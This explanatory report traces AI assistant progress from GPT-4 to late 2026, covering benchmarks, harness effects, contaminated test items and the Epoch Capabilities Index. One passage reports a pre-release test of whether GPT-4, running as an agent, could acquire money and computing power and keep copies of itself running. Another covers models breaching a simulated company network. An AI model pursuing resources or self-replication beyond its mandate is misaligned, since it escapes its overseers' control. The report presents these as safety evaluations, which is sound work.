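# How fast AI assistants improved after GPT-4, and how fast they were expected to

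## GPT-4 in March 2023 and the terms used to describe progress since

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks when a person asks in ordinary language. Each one runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, which the US company OpenAI released in November 2022, made such assistants widely known. It first ran on a model called GPT-3.5, and OpenAI released that model's successor, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023.

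GPT-4 is a good starting point for measuring progress, partly because OpenAI published so much to compare later models against. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits the release with setting a pattern for later ones by reporting test scores, safety findings and admitted weaknesses together. For about a year, GPT-4 also had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI estimates from many tests.

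### What people got, and what they did with it

GPT-4 could take in images as well as text, but at launch the public got text only. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus could use it up to a cap, and software developers joined a waiting list, as OpenAI explained in its launch post. The standard version could handle 8,192 tokens at once. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and by OpenAI's own conversion that comes to about a dozen pages. Developers paid the equivalent of $30 per million tokens sent and $60 per million received. For comparison, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, and gives Claude Fable 5.2, from the rival company Anthropic, a limit of a million tokens. (The fall in price flatters the newer models somewhat, since they tend to write far more tokens before they answer.)

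Just before GPT-4 arrived, OpenAI said people found ChatGPT useful for drafting and editing, brainstorming, help with programming, and learning about new topics. AIwire (2023) reported that Khan Academy built its Khanmigo tutor on the new model. OpenAI's own staff used GPT-4 in customer support, sales, content moderation and programming. In most of these uses, a person read the answer and decided what to do with it.

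### The launch scores and the bar exam dispute

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave the scores that later models had to beat. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, and 67.0% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems graded by running the code. But its results were uneven, and in contests on the programming site Codeforces it ranked below the 5th percentile of human competitors. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams used to test it, but acknowledged that a minority of the exam questions had appeared in its training data.

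GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, drew the most attention. OpenAI put GPT-4 around the top tenth of test-takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom tenth. Three months earlier, Bommarito and Katz had tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) and found that the right answer was among its top two choices 71% of the time. They expected a language model to pass that part "in the near future". They then helped to run the full exam on GPT-4.

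The source of the top-tenth figure is less clear. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for it in OpenAI's references, and the body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The most likely source is a chart from the state of Illinois for its February exam, which puts a score of 300 out of 400 at the 90th percentile; GPT-4 scored 298. But many who fail in July retake the exam in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters, who score much lower than first-time candidates.

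Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups of test-takers. It falls to about the 68th percentile among the July candidates. He estimated that it would place at the 62nd percentile among people sitting the exam for the first time and roughly the 48th among those who passed. Its essays lower the result, placing near the 15th percentile among people who passed. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the original team had graded the essays, so even the 15th percentile may be too high.

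The original researchers reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. His estimates for first-timers and for passers assume that scores follow a bell curve, so the exact percentiles may be somewhat off. But some downward correction seems unavoidable, because most February test-takers have already failed the exam, which makes them the wrong comparison group for a claim about the "top 10% of test-takers". GPT-4 still passed, though its essays were weak compared with those of people who become lawyers. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gives its score as 297, one point below OpenAI's figure, and both scores are above even Arizona's high threshold of 273.

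### What GPT-4 could not do

OpenAI openly acknowledged that GPT-4 made up facts, made simple reasoning errors, and could be confidently wrong without checking its work. The model knew little of events after September 2021 and did not learn from experience. PYMNTS reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "still flawed, still limited" on launch day.

GPT-4 was weaker still when it had to act on its own. Before the release, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the organisation METR, test early versions of the model as an autonomous program. ARC ran the model in a simple loop in which it wrote out its reasoning and a command, a computer ran the command, and the result went back to the model for the next step. The model could also hand parts of the work to copies of itself. ARC tested whether this program could acquire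 money and computing resources and keep copies of itself running, and OpenAI reported that it was ineffective at this. ARC had neither the final model nor a version trained for the task, so the result may understate what GPT-4 could do. It is consistent, however, with METR's later finding that GPT-4 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes.

### The vocabulary

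From here on, an assistant means a language model that a company offers to users to answer questions and do tasks on request, as ChatGPT does when it drafts a letter. An agent is an assistant that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, files or a command line. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026 can work as an agent. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes it moving between browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person would, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists tasks such as filling in online forms and updating customer records.

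A benchmark, such as MMLU, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare models. The frontier is the best score any model has reached by a given date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and its newer Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. Fable 5.1 therefore did not raise the frontier, but the model GPT-6 Astra raised it to 97.6%.

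Every benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness, the software around the model during the test. The harness includes the prompts, the tools, the method of storing earlier steps, and the limits on time or money. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, using its own harness with two settings changed. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* cautions that not all models take this test in the same configuration, and mentions persistent memory as one feature that can change the result.

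In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a person or a program gives it a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI used it on GPT-4, with human ratings as the reward, to make the model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam performance came almost entirely from its earlier training on text, and that reinforcement learning did not improve it and even lowered it unless engineers took care.

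That changed with reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write out their working at length before they answer. Typically, a model is rewarded when a program confirms that it has solved a mathematics problem correctly. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was the first reasoning model available to the public. By December 2026, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* described reasoning models as central to the previous two years of improvement. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but few people in the field would disagree.

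Reasoning models also introduced effort settings, with which users can often choose how much computing goes into an answer. The longer a model works on a question, the more computing it uses. Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons before it replies, with an effort setting that starts at "high". These settings complicate rankings. In late November 2026, the blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led one widely used index at its maximum setting, but that the leading models tied at the setting below it.

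### Can it, how often, and is the result usable?

People arguing about how good assistants have become often mix up whether a model can do a task at all, how often it succeeds, and whether anyone can use the result without fixing it.

SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI gave the models up to four attempts at each task, which separates whether a model can solve a task at all from how reliably it does so. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

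If every task were equally hard for Sol and each attempt were independent, its chance of at least one success in four would be 1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴, or about 96%. Sol reached only 68.7%, so its failures must have clustered on tasks that it could rarely or never do. Astra's main weakness was inconsistency. It solved nearly every task at least once, and its remaining failures on a single attempt were mostly on tasks that another attempt would solve.

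A stricter rule counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right on every attempt. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test built on real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average score on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it failed the remaining questions every time, to 92.5%, if it failed each of them only once. People who quote different measures can therefore seem to disagree about the same model when both are right.

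Usability is harder to score. Many agent benchmarks give partial credit, so Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, does not mean it finished 72.6% of the jobs. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, is stricter. On its main measure, a submission with one material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero, which is closer to how a law firm would treat it. Even a rule like that assumes the model has understood the request. thezvi found that GPT-6.2 Astra solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted, and most of the user feedback he collected was negative. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do to make the new models "nice to work with".

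GPT-4's launch scores measure little of this. Its 67% on HumanEval, for example, is the share of problems for which its code passed the tests. The score doesn't measure whether the model would solve the same problems again or whether a programmer would keep the code.

### Landmark models, 2023 to 2026

The table lists models that changed what assistants could do or how people could use them. Its descriptions of the autumn 2026 models rely largely on the developers' own claims, including Anthropic's account of a prototype operating system in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* and the product descriptions in Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026). Google released one more model, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November, but it promotes Neon for its speed and calls Gemini 4 Carbon its most powerful model. In early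 December, thezvi's *AI #197* still called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model.

| Model | Developer | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | A pass on the bar exam; image input, though not yet for the public |
| o1 | OpenAI | September 2024 (preview), December 2024 (full) | First reasoning model open to the public |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Anthropic | October 2024 | Public trial of a model that operates a computer by screen, mouse and keyboard |
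| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | A strong reasoning model that anyone could download |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | One product that chooses between a quick reply and long reasoning |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | Access for selected organisations only, because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | Faster and more accurate work across ordinary desktop programs; 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier |
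| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | Coordinated over 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10 November 2026 | Google's strongest model for long projects; a preview feature starts a team of agents from one prompt |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on the agent benchmark Agents' Last Exam, at under a third of the cost |

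## Tests with fixed answers: how they are scored and how long they lasted

Most of the scores that AI companies publish, including GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU, come from tests with fixed answers. A test's creators either set the correct answers in advance or write a program that can recognise them, so nobody has to judge each reply. This makes the tests cheap to run and easy to repeat on new models, which has also made it easy to see them become less useful over time.

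### One run, from question to score

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a typical but hard test of this kind. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it with help from more than 1,000 experts. The final set has 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives one example: "In Greek mythology, who was Jason's maternal great-grandfather?" Another question describes a block sliding along a rail with a rod attached to it, and the model has to work out how the forces relate. Every question has a short answer that a marker can check.

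The testing company Artificial Analysis sends the model each question in a standard prompt. The model can reason at length but submits only one answer. A second language model checks whether that answer matches the reference answer, allowing small differences in numbers. The score is the percentage of answers the second model accepts. Testers call this pass@1 because the model gets one try at each question.

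Some of the choices testers make can change the score substantially. Claude Mythos Preview got 56.8% from reasoning alone and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an extract from Anthropic's documentation for the model. Because people discuss the exam online, a model that searches the web may find leaked answers. Anthropic blocked the sites it knew about, had another Claude model check the transcripts for leaks, and marked confirmed cases wrong.

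Refusals also complicate scoring. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the HLE questions under Anthropic's safety policies. Artificial Analysis had the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer those questions instead, and the resulting score was 53%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* found that, across several tests, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but ranked much lower when testers counted refusals as failures.

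Even with these choices settled, a score has some chance error. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or two percentage points either way for a score of 55% on 2,500 questions. In its rankings, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* counts one model as better than another only when their margins do not overlap, so several models can share a rank.

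### From MMLU to ARC-AGI-3

When MMLU came out in 2020, GPT-3 had the highest score, 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2% by 2025. GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions that are hard to answer with a web search. Companies usually report results on a subset called GPQA Diamond. Scale AI wrote in 2025 that the leading models had reached or passed human level on both tests, so a high score on either was no longer a strong sign of progress.

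HLE was meant to be harder. Its builders tried every submitted question on the leading models and threw out those the models got right. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempted submissions passed, and human reviewers cut them to 2,500. At the launch in January 2025, OpenAI's o1 did best with 8.3%, while human experts score around 90% in their own fields. The launch score was low partly because of this filtering, and some of the later rise may come from newer models having different gaps in their knowledge. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists 70.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro with tools in October 2026, but it takes the figure from the developer, Moonshot, and doesn't record the harness.

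Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, whose hardest level is Tier 4. Epoch acknowledges that OpenAI paid for the test's development and has exclusive access to part of it. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% may still be correct, but it would be more convincing if the model did as well on problems OpenAI has never had access to.

The ARC-AGI tests require no specialist knowledge. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few examples of an input and the matching output, works out the rule, and applies it to a new input. ARC-AGI-3 instead uses small turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the goal by playing. The best model scored 0.37%. People with no preparation had solved all 135 games before the launch in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

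Those two results are not on the same scale. On each level of a game, a model's score is (human actions ÷ model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves that change the game count as actions, so reasoning does not lower the score. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, describes an easier baseline, the median among players who finished the level. If the official score now uses that median, results from March and September are not strictly comparable, though the change could hardly explain a rise from 0.37% to 62.7%.

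SWE-bench tests programming on real open-source projects. The model gets a project's code and a report of a fault, and changes the code to fix it. Automated checks then test whether the fault is gone and everything else still works. SWE-bench Verified is a smaller set of these tasks that human programmers vetted, and SWE-bench Pro has longer and harder ones. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra includes neither of these two versions, and gives results for newer coding tests instead.

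The table gives launch scores for MMLU, HLE and ARC-AGI-3. For the other tests, it compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using figures OpenAI published in September 2026.

| Test | What the model has to do | Earlier score | Latest high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer a multiple-choice question in one of 57 subjects | 43.9% (GPT-3, at launch in 2020) | 90.2% (GPT-4.1, 2025) |
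| GPQA Diamond | Answer a graduate-level multiple-choice science question | 94.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| HLE, without tools | Give a short answer to an expert-level question; human experts score about 90% in their own fields | 8.3% (o1, at launch in January 2025) | 56.8% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, version 2 | Solve a research-level mathematics problem | 83.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
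| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a rule from examples and apply it | 97.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026) | 98.5% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with harder rules | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026) | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn and win a game without instructions; people have solved every game | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at launch in March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

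### Broken items

Some test questions have a wrong answer in the key or no right answer. Lee estimates that around 6.5% of MMLU questions are faulty, so even a model that knew everything would be unlikely to score much above 93%. GPT-4.1 scored 1.5 points higher than GPT-4o, the leader a year earlier. That gain is small compared with the share of faulty questions, which is more than four times as large.

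Coding tests tend to go wrong in the scoring. A correct fix will fail if the checks require a detail that the bug report never mentioned. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro and found broken items in both, even though programmers had vetted Verified to keep such items out. Epoch AI also had to correct FrontierMath. The 97.6% in the table is for the corrected version and is not comparable with scores on the original problems.

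Correcting a test does not always change scores much. Scale AI invited the public to report errors in HLE until March 2025, then removed questions with confirmed errors and questions whose answers were easy to look up. Models scored about the same on the final version as on the draft. Faulty questions also affect every model that takes the test, so they lower the highest achievable score more than they change the ranking.

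### Answers the model may have seen

Many test questions end up on the internet, and from there in the text that language models train on. A model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Test builders try to guard against this with private questions. Scale AI, for example, keeps a hidden set for HLE to check whether models do suspiciously better on the public set.

OpenAI ran a similar check on ExploitBench, a security test that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but its training data might have included these flaws, so OpenAI built a second set from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that set, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Astra's 100% therefore greatly overstates how well it does on newer flaws, though the drop may be partly because those flaws are harder to exploit.

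Practice on the same type of puzzle can also help, even if the model has never seen the actual test items. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, against a previous record of 7.8%. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games.

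Guanghan Ning's private puzzle test, Witness, somewhat supports that suspicion. Opus 5 tied with two other leading models on it, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on this kind of puzzle, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Both explanations may well be partly right.

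### Two scores on the same day

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both were for the same hidden set of games, but they differed in how much of its earlier work the model could keep.

ARC Prize's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier parts of a long session so that the model can still use them.

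The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the Standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across six effort settings. With the Provider Adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to "none". The better result also cost less, about $19,000 for the run compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% with that harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives 38.3% for the same model with OpenAI's settings. That is nearly five times as much, so the "tripled" in OpenAI's title probably refers to a different set of games. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, largely accepted the complaint. He would still rule out a harness built for the benchmark,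 but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them and the tester reports them.

Chollet's line seems about right, given what a custom-built harness can do. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Most of the skill in the first result presumably came from the people who built the harness. The Provider Adapter contains no such knowledge of the games. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the 99.9% score is closer to what a developer could get from Astra with OpenAI's own features switched on.

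Some critics suspect OpenAI of rerunning tests under slightly different conditions until a better score comes up, which would be worse than using a favourable harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* relays a report in Fortune that a draft of OpenAI's announcement had 98.6% where the published page had 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed OpenAI's shifting figures to such reruns. This pair of numbers has a more ordinary explanation. Both appear in ARC Prize's results, 98.6% at the "max" effort setting and 99.9% at "high", and OpenAI states that it publishes the best score at any setting. OpenAI is still picking the best of six runs, but the other five are public. The researchers also found that OpenAI had halved a published hallucination rate and then changed it back, which is harder to explain.

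### When every model scores near the top

By 2024, the best models' scores on MMLU were too close together to distinguish them. According to Lee, these models have all scored between 88% and 93% since then. Differences that small could be noise, and AI companies have mostly stopped reporting MMLU scores.

GPQA Diamond also no longer separates leading models reliably. In OpenAI's September table, Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, scores 95.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 93.7%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a much harder test of work at a command line, Gemini scores 19.1% and Claude 55.8%, so someone who chose between them by GPQA score would pick the wrong model for that kind of work.

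Newer tests are going out of use faster. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond and HLE as legacy tests and uses HLE-Diamond instead. HLE had lasted less than two years, though Scale AI intended it to be the last academic exam of its kind. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75 on Artificial Analysis' new robotics test, which was still a research preview. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that its staff were already adding harder tasks.

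### How long the builders expected their tests to last

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) said at its launch that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. Progress was slightly slower, and the best score in mid-February 2026 was still 48.4%.

ARC Prize underestimated the models. It expected that they might solve its games but would need many more moves than people, and that this gap would last. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median player on 96% of levels. The blogger Alberto made a closer forecast in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, when the record was 7.8%. Half in jest, he extended the line on the chart and predicted saturation by the end of the year. Scores reached saturation in September on the Provider Adapter harness, but Astra was still missing more than a third of the marks on the Standard harness.

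The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a less accurate prediction. It spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, two months older, solved it in all 11 runs it could finish, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

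The prediction was not tested entirely fairly. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI accidentally set up the network so that the models started with more internal access than intended, though they still had no login details. AISI plans to correct this and also test models from outside the network. That version may be harder for models.

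AISI kept raising its forecasts, but progress still exceeded them all year, according to its statement in CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones, an easier AISI network.

### Rankings hold up better than gaps

Despite these objections, the ranking of models is still informative, at least between one generation and the next. GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol on every test in OpenAI's September tables that has a score for both. It also leads on both the old and new versions of ExploitBench, and on ARC-AGI-3 with either kind of harness. Faulty questions and public answers could explain this only if they favoured the newer model every time, which seems unlikely.

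But OpenAI chose which tests to publish. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis found several tests on which Astra did worse than Sol, including ones for customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. The ranking of rival models from the same few months is also much less certain. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by ten points on FrontierMath but trails it by eight on HLE with tools. On the main set of FrontierCode 1.1, a programming test, Astra, Opus 5 and Fable 5 all score between 53.3% and 53.5%. This is one reason some testers combine many tests into an index.

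A reader learns far less from the size of a gap. Astra scored about 1.3 times as high as Sol on the old ExploitBench and about seven times as high on the new one, although the models were the same. The scoring rule can also widen a gap. With the official harness, Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 is eight times Sol's 7.8%, but the formula squares the ratio of the human's moves to the model's. If both models had finished every level, each at a constant ratio to the human's moves, Sol would have needed about 3.6 times as many moves as the human and Astra about 1.3 times as many, which is less than a threefold difference.

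## Combining many tests into one scale, and whether progress sped up

Tests go out of use so quickly that a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few useful tests in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fitting about 40 tests and 200 models to one scale. Epoch AI maintains a public version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Researchers at Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper and contributed to it.

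### One number per model

The method works much like chess ratings, where a player has a rating and a chess puzzle can have one too. Each model gets a number for its ability. Each test gets a number for its difficulty and another for its steepness, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model's expected score on a test is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (*A* − *D*)))

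where *A* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *s* is its steepness. Mathematicians call this S-shaped curve a logistic function. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Well below that point the score flattens out near zero, and well above it the score flattens out near 100%. (Multiple-choice tests need an adjustment for guessing.)

An example with invented numbers shows how an easy test and a hard test end up on the same scale. Suppose both tests have a steepness of 0.1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 120. An old model has a score on only the easy test, a new model has a score on only the hard one, and a model released between them has scores on both.

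| Invented model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken | 120 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 140 |
| New | not taken | 50% | 160 |

The old model scores 50% on the easy test, so its ability is 120. The middle model scores 88% on that test, which puts its ability 20 points higher, at 140, because 1/(1 + e^(−0.1 × 20)) is about 0.88. It scores 12% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 20 points above the model's ability, at 160. The new model scores 50% on the hard test, so its ability is also 160, which is 40 points above the old model's, although the two never took the same test. Neither test alone would have measured that gap well, since the old model would get about 2% on the hard test and the new one about 98% on the easy test.

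The result depends heavily on the middle model. If its developer had trained it on questions like those in the hard test, it might have scored 27% there instead of 12%. The hard test would then look ten points easier, and the new model's ability would be estimated at 150 even though its own score had not changed.

With real data, Epoch does not know the abilities, difficulties or steepnesses beforehand, so a program adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Many models link each pair of tests, so one odd score matters less than in the example, and Epoch normally leaves out models with fewer than four scores. But leaked answers and favourable harnesses still affect the index if they shift many scores in the same direction. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, and that a single number oversimplifies. A model that is excellent at mathematics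 and poor at customer support still gets only one ability number.

### What a point means

The formula does not determine where zero is or how large a point is. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving every steepness, would leave the predicted scores the same. Epoch therefore chooses two values, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, and the rest follow from those. Ho and colleagues used different units, in which the frontier rose by about 0.6 a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That gap is about 12 points on the ECI. Because zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

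Scores also shift when Epoch AI adds new results and refits the scale. In an analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI put GPT-4 at 125.8 and Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of GPT-5.2. In its data of 1 September 2026, GPT-4 is at 126.2 and GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, so a lead of a point or two between models released around the same time means little.

### The frontier since GPT-4

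The table lists the main steps in the frontier from that September edition. The intervals come from repeating the whole fit on 500 resampled versions of the data.

| Released | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | fixed |
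| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

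GPT-4 kept the highest score for almost a year, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points higher, a difference far too small to be sure of. The first models whose whole interval lay above GPT-4's were OpenAI's first two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. So for about eighteen months after GPT-4's release, the index gives at most moderate evidence that anyone had built a better model.

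The frontier rose by less than four points between March 2023 and June 2024, then by more than six in the next twelve weeks with o1-mini.

These data predate GPT-6 Astra and the models of November 2026. If the trend since September 2024 continued, the top score would have reached about 168 by mid-November. Epoch's 90% range for a new top-scoring model at that date is roughly 164 to 174.

### When the pace changed

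Epoch AI looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines, joined at a bend, to the frontier. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest errors. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. The data covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but the fit depends on the 17 that had ever held the lead.

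With so few data points, the date of the change is uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. When Epoch resampled the frontier data, the bent line beat a single straight line about 80% or 90% of the time, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the bent line's extra parameters. This is fairly good evidence that the pace changed.

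That interval ends a few weeks before the first reasoning models were released. This does not rule them out as a cause, because Epoch required the two lines to meet. If the frontier jumped suddenly in September 2024, the bend would have to come earlier so that the steeper line could pass through the jump.

In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI drew separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models by 6. For simplicity, Epoch counted every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model, so the non-reasoning line ends there.

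The average of 6 points a year covers an uneven pace. The best non-reasoning score hardly moved during the year GPT-4 led, then rose from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 over the next twelve months. That 11-point gain is not far below the reasoning models' 14 points a year. The choice of endpoints inflates it a little, and the intervals around both scores are several points wide. Still, it suggests that non-reasoning models had also begun to improve faster in 2024, and that reasoning was not the only cause of the speedup.

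Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the same question using four measures: the ECI; METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can finish; a measure Epoch built from several mathematics tests; and another it built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then repeated this with later cut-offs.

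Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best description of those three used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast. But several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted almost as well, so the data are not yet enough to distinguish a single change of pace in 2024 from progress that keeps getting faster. The two lead to very different forecasts for 2027.

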